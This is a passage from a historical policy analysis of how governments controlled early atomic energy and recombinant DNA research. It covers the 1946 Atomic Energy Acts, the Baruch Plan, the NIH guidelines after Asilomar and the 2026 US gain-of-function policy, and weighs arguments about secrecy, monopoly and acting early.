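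The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the authority and stages that the consultants had proposed, but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no great power could veto. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He said that the United States would yield national control as far as each stage required, and that national bodies should be subordinate to the authority to the extent it needed.

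Section 8 suited a transfer of control in stages, because it cancelled only what conflicted with an international agreement at the time. If the Senate had approved a treaty along the lines Baruch proposed, the international authority's takeover of uranium and thorium would have ended the AEC's power to license and requisition ore wherever that power conflicted with the authority's control. The authority's takeover of the production plants would have ended the AEC's exclusive ownership of plants and fissionable material. The AEC could still have licensed peaceful uses at home under international rules.

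The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a three-page text, which the United Nations recorded as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report, describes its main terms. States would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Each government would police itself. Under section 8, such a treaty would have ended the AEC's power to make bombs but left its ownership, licences and secrecy rules in place. Congress is very unlikely to have considered a ban enforced by Soviet courts an effective safeguard.

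On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved its first report, including Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back. The commission's third report, in May 1948, recorded a stalemate. Soviet and Ukrainian delegates still wanted a convention banning the weapons, and United Nations records show that the Ukrainian delegate accused the Americans of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions by suspending the commission's work. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

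*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises studies that blame the failure on Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, and one that concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Wu also faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. But better diplomacy might not have been enough. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

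### Whether the domestic law came too early

In the autumn of 1945 the State Department did not want domestic control to run ahead of foreign policy. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) records Robert Patterson, the new Secretary of War, telling his colleagues on 10 October that the department had wanted Truman's October message to Congress to deal with both. But Byrnes, who headed the department, wanted to work out a decent peace before discussing the bomb with anybody, and had begged Stimson, Patterson's predecessor, to keep international consultation out of the message.

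Oppenheimer told Byrnes that the United States should have approached Stalin a month earlier and that Congress should delay the pending bill. Byrnes replied that he thought the bill good on the whole and that Oppenheimer did not know enough about foreign affairs. The State Department minutes of 23 October also record that Patterson believed he had since changed Oppenheimer's mind.

The finished Act made one part of the negotiations harder. The consultants had argued that delegates to the UN commission needed some facts that were still secret, mostly about peaceful uses, and enough knowledge to be sure the Americans were hiding nothing relevant. But from August 1946 the law forbade exchanges of information on industrial uses until safeguards existed, and the delegates were meeting to design those safeguards. The AEC could get round this by publishing the information, if it judged that publication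 would do no harm. But the AEC did not take over until January 1947, after the UN commission had adopted its first report.

Wu suggests that the law may also have affected how other governments saw the talks. Civilian control and the supersession clause may have persuaded them that the Americans were sincere, while the strict secrecy may have led them to think the United States meant to keep its monopoly. She cites no foreign reaction. Stalin probably did not want the agreement anyway, so passing the law later would have been unlikely to win him over.

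### The break with Britain and Canada

The Act did much clearer damage to America's allies. Roosevelt and Churchill had made the Quebec Agreement in August 1943 to pool British and American work on the bomb, and a joint committee with a Canadian member supervised it. The agreement let the American president decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed another paper calling for "full and effective cooperation".

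Section 8 protected neither promise. It covered only agreements that were made after the Act and approved by the Senate or Congress, whereas the Quebec Agreement was three years old and so secret that most of Congress had never heard of it. The rest of the law made no exception for allies. It forbade the AEC to supply fissionable material to any foreign government, banned helping to produce the material abroad, and made it a crime to disclose restricted data to secure an advantage for "any foreign nation". Yet the AEC itself could buy fissionable material and plants overseas.

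Co-operation was already weakening before the Act. At the October 1945 meeting the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, feared that the British would use the joint committee to reopen the question of the bomb, and was inclined to treat the committee as defunct. In April 1946 Truman told Attlee that the November paper did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. Congress then made this policy law, so Truman could no longer reverse it himself.

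In January 1948 the American, British and Canadian governments agreed on a limited exchange, known as the *modus vivendi*, but it left out most of what Britain wanted. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a good deal about the bomb, but they had to develop their own production plants without American help. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. The ban had delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive, but had not prevented it.

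### Repairs in 1951, 1954 and 1958

Congress reopened the exchange in three steps.

| Year | What the United States could share | Who had to agree | What it still could not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material | All five commissioners; the President in writing, on the National Security Council's advice; then 30 days before the Joint Committee | Weapon design; anything with a nation that threatened the United States |
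| 1954 | The same data, plus industrial uses and safety; reactors and fuel; for defence partners, the size, weight and effects of weapons | The President in writing, after the partner gave guarantees; then 30 days before the Joint Committee | Weapon design |
| 1958 | Weapon design data, non-nuclear weapon parts and material for weapons, for allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own | The President; Congress could block the agreement within 60 days | Complete nuclear weapons |

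The US Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) left the safeguards trigger and the supersession clause unchanged and only added an exception. The commissioners had to approve an exchange unanimously, so any one of them could stop it, although the AEC decided most other matters by majority.

The changes of 1954 went much further. By then, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) notes, both the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, so the United States had less to gain from absolute secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954) put co-operation with allies first among the bill's three aims. The Senate sent the bill back for further negotiation that August because of disagreements over patents and electric power rather than co-operation with allies.

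The U.S. Congress kept a form of the safeguards trigger in section 141, which barred the exchange of restricted data until an "international arrangement" had established effective safeguards, "except as authorized by section 144". Congress no longer had to pass a joint resolution, but this change had little effect because section 144 allowed nearly all the exchanges the government now wanted. Under section 123, the government could make "agreements for cooperation" with individual countries, which had to promise to protect the information and not to use the material for weapons.

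Congress also kept the 1946 supersession clause, under which the national law would give way to an international arrangement, as sections 121 and 122, but it excluded agreements for cooperation from the definition of an international arrangement. Otherwise presidents might have used these agreements, which the United States was about to sign in large numbers, to set aside the statute that authorised them. In section 124 Congress let the President join an international pool for peaceful uses, but only if the cooperation followed section 123, so the international agreement had to satisfy the national law.

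Congress passed the last of these amendments to the Act on 2 July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Britain and the United States signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, restoring the access Britain had lost when the Act cut it off to protect the secret of the bomb. Only Britain met the test of substantial progress, because it had built its own bomb. Canada had been a partner in the same wartime project but had chosen not to build a bomb, so it did not qualify for weapon designs.

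### How interim control became permanent

The safeguards Congress was waiting for in 1946 were never created, and it never passed the joint resolution. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much narrower powers than Baruch's authority. It could supply and inspect civil nuclear projects if governments agreed, but it did not own the world's uranium or plants. As Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the instruments that came into use were the ones states would accept, not the most foolproof ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, other countries accept inspections and the United States keeps its weapons.

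Neither treaty required Congress to give up ownership, licensing or secrecy, so the supersession clause cancelled almost nothing. In 1959 the United States signed an ordinary agreement for cooperation with the agency. The clause is still law, as is much of Britain's Act of 1946. Canada did not replace its 1946 Act until 2000.

The law's design helps to explain why it lasted. It had no expiry date, so it stayed in force unless someone acted, and replacing it would have required the consent of the Soviet Union and two-thirds of the Senate. Congress also kept the right to judge whether safeguards were good enough, and many members did not want to share the secrets anyway. An expiry date would have forced Congress to vote again after the talks failed in 1949, but in the middle of the Cold War it would almost certainly have renewed the law.

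The amendments also reduced the pressure to replace the Act. The strongest complaints came from allies and, by the 1950s, from companies that wanted to build reactors, and Congress satisfied both by adding exceptions and licences to the existing law. Meanwhile, the law had come to serve purposes unrelated to a future treaty. The AEC was producing weapons and licensing power stations, and someone would have had to regulate the safety of those stations under any international scheme.

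Parts of the original regime disappeared for domestic reasons. In 1964, once private companies were running reactors and could buy the fuel, Congress ended compulsory government ownership of fissionable material. It kept the licences that controlled who could hold the material.

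## Control through research funding: recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and the United States controlled this new and possibly dangerous technology without passing a law about it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded much of the country's biomedical research, made safety rules a condition of its grants. The government did not own the materials or keep the results secret. Researchers who did not need federal money could legally ignore the rules.

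Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources with enzymes and joining the pieces. They often insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign gene too.

### The pause and the Asilomar vote

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the Academy turned to the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. His committee replied in July 1974 with an open letter in *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability that their strains did not already have. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including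 those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The committee was worried because the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease. It also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. It admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work.

The committee could not enforce any of this. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. It probably helped that few laboratories could yet do the work, and that anyone who broke the pause would have had to admit it to publish.

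The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, along with some outside experts, and did not seek official government representatives. On the last day the participants voted by show of hands on each part of a draft statement. Nearly all agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers contained the organisms, so the people whose experiments were affected decided when to restart them.

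### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH spent sixteen months turning the Asilomar principles into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee debated three versions in public, and a second committee, which included lawyers, ethicists and consumer representatives, reviewed the result. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH 1976). NIH published its draft assessment of their environmental effects eleven weeks later, in September.

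Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, described the system in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). NIH banned anyone it funded from using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, splicing in genes for potent toxins such as botulinus, or releasing altered organisms into the environment. For all other experiments, NIH used the source of the DNA to estimate the hazard and assigned two kinds of containment. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment meant using organisms that could hardly survive outside it.

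| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and, at P3, air pressure below that of the surrounding building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | The ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K12, with existing plasmids or viruses to carry the DNA |
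| EK2 | A weakened system in which, by laboratory test, no more than one in a hundred million of the carried genes would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other environments |

NIH acknowledged that the hazard estimates were conjecture. It therefore set the containment levels high at the start, planned to lower them only on substantial evidence, and promised to review the guidelines at least once a year. Congress had set no such timetable for reviewing the Atomic Energy Act.

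The researcher had the main responsibility for safety. Each institution needed a biohazard committee to certify its laboratories, and the NIH panels that judged grant applications checked the researcher's estimate of the hazard. If a panel and the researcher could not agree, the dispute went to the advisory committee or to NIH's recombinant DNA office. In July 1976, thirteen of the advisory committee's fourteen members were scientists or physicians, and the other was a professor of public affairs. One of the thirteen, David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter.

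NIH could punish violations by ending a grant, and from 1978 it could also cut off an institution's other funds for recombinant DNA research. In 1981 it withdrew some of the grants of Martin Cline, an American physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without approval. NIH could punish him for work done abroad, but only because he depended on its grants.

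### Copying a chicken gene

Suppose a university biologist in early 1977 wants to copy the chicken gene for a protein in egg white. The experiment is not on the banned list. The simplest method is a "shotgun" experiment, in which the biologist breaks up all the chicken's DNA, inserts the pieces into bacteria and looks for the colony that carries the right gene. Nobody knows what else the pieces contain, so NIH requires P3 and EK2 containment.

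The biologist needs a laboratory that meets the P3 standard and must use a weakened host that the NIH director has certified on the advisory committee's recommendation. By January 1977 the director has certified one modified virus and one strain of *E. coli* for use with either of two plasmids. The grant application must include an estimate of the hazard, a containment plan and the institution's certificate that it has the necessary facilities.

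Once the biologist has found the colony, analysed it rigorously and shown that it contains no harmful genes, the work can move down to P2 and EK1. If the biologist first purifies the chicken gene to 99 per cent and shows that it is harmless, NIH allows the work to start one step lower, at P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

An experiment with monkey DNA required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, because NIH thought that primate genes and viruses were the most likely to harm people. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so NIH had limited the experiment to the few P4 laboratories without banning it. These rules did not bind companies, whose biologists could have done any of these experiments on an ordinary bench.

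### Cambridge and the bills of 1977

Other federal agencies adopted the NIH guidelines for their own grantees, but none had authority over private laboratories in general. This gap mattered because companies were already forming. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped found Genentech in 1976 to make drugs using recombinant DNA.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first to make the NIH guidelines binding on all researchers within its borders, whoever funded them. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council imposed a moratorium on work at P3 and above. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, who questioned scientists from both sides for months. The board recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond NIH's, and in February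 1977 the council wrote the guidelines and the extra precautions into an ordinance.

The following month a federal interagency committee recommended national legislation, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records. Senator Edward Kennedy took up the Carter administration's bill, which would have required laboratories to be licensed and researchers to register their projects, and rewrote it to give these powers to an independent national commission. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a House bill that left regulation with the health department. Kennedy would also have let states and cities set stricter rules than the national standard, while universities wanted a single standard to avoid local restrictions like Cambridge's in other towns.

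In March 1977 many biologists accepted that some law was coming, but later that year they turned against it. Roy Curtiss, the member of the NIH committee who had engineered the certified strain, wrote to Fredrickson that he no longer thought experiments with K12 endangered the public. In June specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K12 into an epidemic strain by accident. Scientific societies took this evidence to Congress. Kennedy gave up his bill in September, the House bill stalled in committee, and another attempt failed in 1978.

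The lobbying would probably not have succeeded without the evidence, because legislators were ready to act on the scientists' own earlier warnings. But the evidence covered only one weakened bacterium, and Congress also dropped the broader question of who would control private work with other organisms. NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme, and many submitted their projects to it.

### Britain's duty to notify

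Britain extended its controls to private firms without passing a special Act. The government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which began work around the start of 1977 and included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists. It advised laboratories on containment case by case. According to Singer, Britain defined the three lower levels of physical containment more strictly than NIH did, and the highest apparently less strictly. Singer also reports that Britain prohibited no experiment outright.

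At first, only custom and the research councils' funding backed GMAG's advice. But Parliament's general workplace safety law of 1974 let ministers make regulations. Under the 1978 regulations, anyone planning genetic manipulation, in a university or a company, had to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforced the 1974 law.

Laboratories had to give notice before starting the research, but they did not need GMAG's consent. Starting without notice was an offence, and safety inspectors could order a halt to dangerous work. The British government therefore knew who was doing the research, which the American government did not, and it did not have to create a new regulator to find out.

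### Relaxing the rules, and the critics

The 1974 letter had asked for experiments to measure the hazard as well as for rules. In the best-known experiment, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* K12 and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. In a major revision in December 1978, NIH lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments from the guidelines. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. In 1982 the advisory committee considered making the rules voluntary, but kept them as a condition of funding.

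Britain relaxed its rules too, using a scheme by the biologist Sydney Brenner, another of the Asilomar organisers. Under it, GMAG estimated the chance that an organism would get into a person, the chance that its foreign gene would work there, and the harm that would follow. NIH had ranked DNA sources largely by their similarity to humans, which was easier to apply but a cruder guide to danger.

Kennedy had said in 1975 that the scientists' efforts were commendable but inadequate, because they alone had decided to start the pause and to end it. Environmental groups objected that NIH both sponsored and supervised the research, the kind of conflict that had recently led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the risk was worse than that of atomic energy, since people could stop splitting atoms but could not recall a new form of life. James Watson,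 by contrast, came to regret signing the 1974 letter, which he considered an overreaction.

The health secretary, Joseph Califano, partly accepted the critics' case in 1978. He enlarged the advisory committee, reserved places on it for experts in law, ethics and public affairs, and required local committees to include members from outside the institution. The critics were right to object to who made the decisions, even though the feared harm did not appear. NIH could correct its overestimate of the risk within a few years because it did not need a vote in Congress, whereas changing an early statute would have required one. Control through funding would have worked much worse if the danger had been real, because a single company could have ignored the rules.

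### Gain-of-function research since 2025

The US government has since used research funding to control experiments whose danger is easier to show. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, and then introduced special reviews.

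In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the others. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

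The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or substantially risks producing them, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's molecules.

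Research that might lead to one of these outcomes needs several approvals. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the work could do so, and an official of the institution certifies the application. A local committee of at least five experts then helps the scientist write a full assessment of the risks and benefits, with a plan to prevent the outcome. A single outside body reviews the assessment and the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists declared no such risk. Violators can lose their federal funds and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

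In 1976 a biologist could look up the source of the DNA to find what kind of laboratory the work required. The new policy prohibits some experiments in any laboratory, and scientists have to predict an experiment's consequences to tell whether it is prohibited. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the ways the policy could be carried out "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy's flexibility because no list can cover everything that biologists might try. He is right about lists, but a scientist who can lose five years of funding over a wrong prediction has a reason to avoid useful work that is close to what is prohibited.

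Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspensions continue until the outside review body exists and the agencies have issued detailed requirements. The deadlines for these were 18 October and 17 November. NIH does not appear to have published its requirements by the end of November, so projects it temporarily paused in 2025 have now waited about a year and a half.

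Federal controls still do not cover all privately funded research, but the gap is narrower than in 1976. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must now check all their research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report risky projects to their main federal funder every year. The government only encourages other institutions to do the same, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that an interagency group was to explore legislation and other ways to cover privately funded research.

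NIH is replacing the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes rules that would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as altered organisms. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH funding, and the agency asked the public how it could encourage institutions without that funding to comply voluntarily.

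## The arguments for and against centralising early

The atomic energy laws of 1946 combined four choices. Congress and Parliament acted early, before anyone knew what the technology would become. They gave control to a single authority, the AEC in the United States and the Minister of Supply in Britain. They imposed secrecy on people outside government, and they gave the authority wide discretion and few standards. Politicians mostly argued for or against the whole package, so a good reason for one choice often helped win support for the other three.

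### Whether the danger could wait

Truman wanted to act early mainly because of the danger. In his message of October 1945, which the Truman Library reprints, he warned that society could not protect itself without prompt action against misuse. Wilmot also feared accidents, which could hurt a laboratory's neighbours as well as its staff. The Spectator's *The Atomic Energy Bill* (1946) defended the British secrecy clause by arguing that in this field "a mistake can only be made once".

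In the second reading debate of 8 October 1946, Raymond Blackburn begged ministers not to rush the bill (Hansard, 1946). He told the Commons that the government already controlled all the country's uranium and thorium, and that the Official Secrets Act already protected the industrial know-how. Richard Law, for the Conservatives, had complained of delay, saying that Britain, the United States and Canada had a lead of only a very few years and that the government had wasted one of them.

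Blackburn had the better case on danger inside Britain, because nobody could do much harm without material that the government held. Law worried about falling behind other countries, but a ban on unlicensed work in Britain could not slow anybody abroad. Waiting also improved the laws. Wilmot said the government had deliberately left several months between publishing the bill and debating it so that outsiders could criticise it, and ministers had amended it as a result. In the United States, ten months of argument led to civilian control in place of the War Department's bill. Truman's argument would have been much stronger if private companies had already owned the uranium.

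### Whether the experts would leave

Truman also argued that delay would scatter the staff of the wartime project. General Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November that the project was losing key people every day because nobody could promise them a future, and that the country could reassemble a laboratory like Los Alamos only in wartime.

Senator McMahon asked whether some scientists were leaving because they wanted more constructive work. Groves agreed that they wanted to return to the academic life they had chosen when young. He was keeping others by giving them time and equipment for their own research and promising better housing. He admitted that he was still recruiting good men. He also planned to cut the workforce from about 70,000 to under 35,000 within two years. Eighteen months later the programme still employed more than 40,000, so the long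 debate had not left the plants without workers, but it is unclear from that total whether the best scientists had stayed.

The staffing argument supported deciding early who would employ the scientists and pay for their work. It did not support secrecy, and Szilard and Anderson had warned that too strict a law would itself keep young scientists away.

### Whether national control had to come first

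Law's strongest argument was that international control would be impossible until each country had national control. Attlee called the bill a sign that Britain was ready to play its full part in an international scheme. According to Hansard, Wilmot gave the practical reason that a treaty limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses would be worthless if the governments that signed it could not control their own nationals.

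Groves reached the same conclusion without relying on a treaty. He told the senators that domestic control was necessary whatever international policy emerged, and that the two questions could and should be considered separately. His argument has held up better because the treaty never came and governments still needed to know who held the material.

The critics in the Commons accepted state control but feared what it might lead to. Henry Usborne, a Labour member, said that unless the bill led to effective international control it was "the beginning of the arms race". Sir William Darling, a Conservative, thought Parliament was building up "competing State machines" when it should have appealed to scientists everywhere. Arthur Palmer regretted that the bill, unlike the American law as he understood it, did not declare acts under it illegal if they conflicted with an international agreement.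 Wilmot promised to do nothing inconsistent with Britain's international obligations but did not put the promise in the bill.

James Ranger, another Labour member, made a narrower objection in his first speech to the House. He welcomed national control, but said that the secrecy clauses would add to the suspicion that already hindered every international conference. He wanted the government to withdraw them publicly and declare that Britain would not use atomic energy as a weapon. Wilmot replied that Britain would not help peace if it alone stopped developing atomic energy. Ranger had not proposed stopping development, and Wilmot did not answer his points about secrecy and weapons.

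Later events support the modest part of Law's argument, since inspectors who began checking civil nuclear programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked from accounts of material that each government kept. The claim that acting first spoils negotiations is much harder to test, because Stalin probably did not want the agreement that Baruch offered. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, mocked the Americans in November 1947 for putting their faith in a secret that had "long ceased to be a secret", but he would have found other complaints. The clearest diplomatic damage was the break with Britain, which came from the ban on sharing information and material, not from early control of uranium at home.

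### How much time secrecy could gain

The strongest case for secrecy was that it would prolong the American lead. Szilard doubted that the lead was worth much. Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reported Szilard's testimony to the Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that the Soviet Union would have the advantage in an atomic arms race. He estimated that it could disperse its industries in two or three years, while the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year. That week The New York Times also reported that scientists at a conference in Denver, including Arthur Compton, wartime director of the Chicago laboratory, had concluded that other nations could build a bomb within three to five years, whatever the Americans kept secret.

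Others thought the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the forecasts of scientists and soldiers, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those of American intelligence.

| Forecaster | When | Time until a rival had the bomb | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
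| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | Five to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Szilard, to the House | October 1945 | Six years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Denver conference | December 1945 | Three to five years | 1948–50 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | About one year at the earliest, most probably four | Mid-1950 to mid-1953 |

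The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA repeated its forecast. That was four years after Hiroshima and three years after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Of the forecasts in the table, only Denver's included the right date.

Groves made the least accurate forecast of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb, although he knew more secrets than anyone else. He had told the senators that he could repeat the whole project in two years with complete authority, but he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and of an economy ruined by war. He also knew that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American buying agency, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Gordin argues that Groves identified the real obstacles but did not account for Stalin's ability to overcome them by depriving the civilian economy of resources and stripping factories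 from Central and Eastern Europe.

In 1948 Groves went further, writing that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in less than ten years even with the complete American blueprints, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*. This undermined his own case for secrecy, because if the blueprints would have helped so little, hiding them could not have gained much time. The physicists at Denver believed that rivals would succeed within five years without the blueprints. On either view, the Soviet Union's industry and uranium supply mattered more than what its scientists could learn from Americans.

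The blueprints did help somewhat. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reports that Gordon Dean, chairman of the AEC, estimated in November 1950 that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. On that estimate, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without Fuchs, close to the dates that Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had expected. But Dean was only guessing, and as head of the agency that kept the secrets, he had some reason to credit a spy rather than Soviet engineers.

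The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came too late to stop the wartime spying. AFSA (1950), the American armed forces' code-breaking agency, recorded that the spy ring had obtained its information during the war and that its key members appeared in Soviet messages of 1944. Time's *Spies* recounts that Fuchs learned the secrets of Los Alamos as a senior member of the British mission there. He went on passing information from Britain after the war, but the Official Secrets Act already bound him as a government scientist. As in the Canadian case, the leak came from an insider, not from the outsiders whom the 1946 Act brought under control. Ord (2022), whose study Hatz summarises, doubts that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos can keep key ideas from a determined rival for long.

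Control of uranium probably gained more time than control of information. Kenneth Pickthorn, a Conservative member, told the Commons in October 1946 that raw material was "the practical point in this problem" and everything else was secondary. Gordin lists the uranium shortage among the factors that most slowed the Soviet project. According to Steury, the Americans had ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. The two governments had cornered the supply by buying it, which did not require the Act. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining its own in the Urals.

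Secrecy also made it harder to judge how much time remained. American agencies could not pool what they knew, and Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally made worse forecasts. CIA analysts had one good clue in January 1947, when an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year, and the only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium ore.

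### Whether secrecy harmed science

Szilard estimated that wartime compartmentalisation had delayed the Americans by eighteen months. He also told the senators that the rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process on their own. If Szilard's figure and Dean's are both roughly right, wartime secrecy delayed the Americans by about as much time as the Soviet Union gained by breaching it.

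Labour MP Wilfrid Vernon predicted in the Commons a "gradual paralysis" of atomic science. He pointed out that physicists from different countries had made the discoveries before 1939 because they could read each other's work. He thought young scientists would avoid a field in which a mistake might put them in prison.

Medicine seemed to offer the clearest examples of the harm secrecy could do. In December 1945 Groves approved and censored a report on the project's medical research. Szilard kept an editorial complaining that scientists knew how much radiation would kill a person but could not publish the figure. Barnett Stross, a doctor and Labour MP, told the Commons that radioactive phosphorus might treat a fatal disease of the bone marrow. He wanted a guarantee that Britain would immediately share any discovery that could save lives.

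The worst of these fears did not come true in the United States. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC supplied isotopes for published research and had decided by the end of 1947 to build its research around laboratories that it owned and universities helped to run. The secrecy rules did more harm to engineers who wanted to design reactors outside the government's programme, and to the British scientists the Act had cut off.

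### Whether a monopoly cost little

Truman had judged the drawbacks of a monopoly small beside the danger, and Groves went further. He told the senators that private industry should have no rights in the field except those it could exercise without harming the country. He wanted one commission, independent of every existing agency, with complete authority. Drawing on his own experience, he said he could repeat the project in two years with complete authority, but that it might take five to ten if others interfered, because somebody would always propose a better process. That is a good argument for putting one person in charge of building a bomb quickly, but a weaker one for letting the same authority decide what everybody else may do.

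The loss from a monopoly depends on what private firms would have done without it, and many people in 1945 and 1946 expected a great deal. Szilard told the Senate committee that atomic power would be cheaper than coal within ten years. Ellis Smith, a Labour member, quoted a newspaper report that it already cost only 25 per cent more than coal. Frederick Erroll, a Conservative, feared that a government used to controlling research would later be tempted to control atomic energy in individual factories.

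Attlee warned the House against over-optimism, and the American industrial studies of 1953 supported his warning. The monopoly therefore suppressed few useful applications in its first years, but nobody could have known this in 1946. If Szilard's forecast had been correct, the monopoly would have suppressed many more.

Truman also compared the monopoly with having no effective control, although a licensing system, such as the one Congress later adopted, was a third possibility. Licensing might have been harder to run in 1946, when the AEC had few inspectors and little experience. Even so, Truman's argument supported government ownership as a temporary measure at most.

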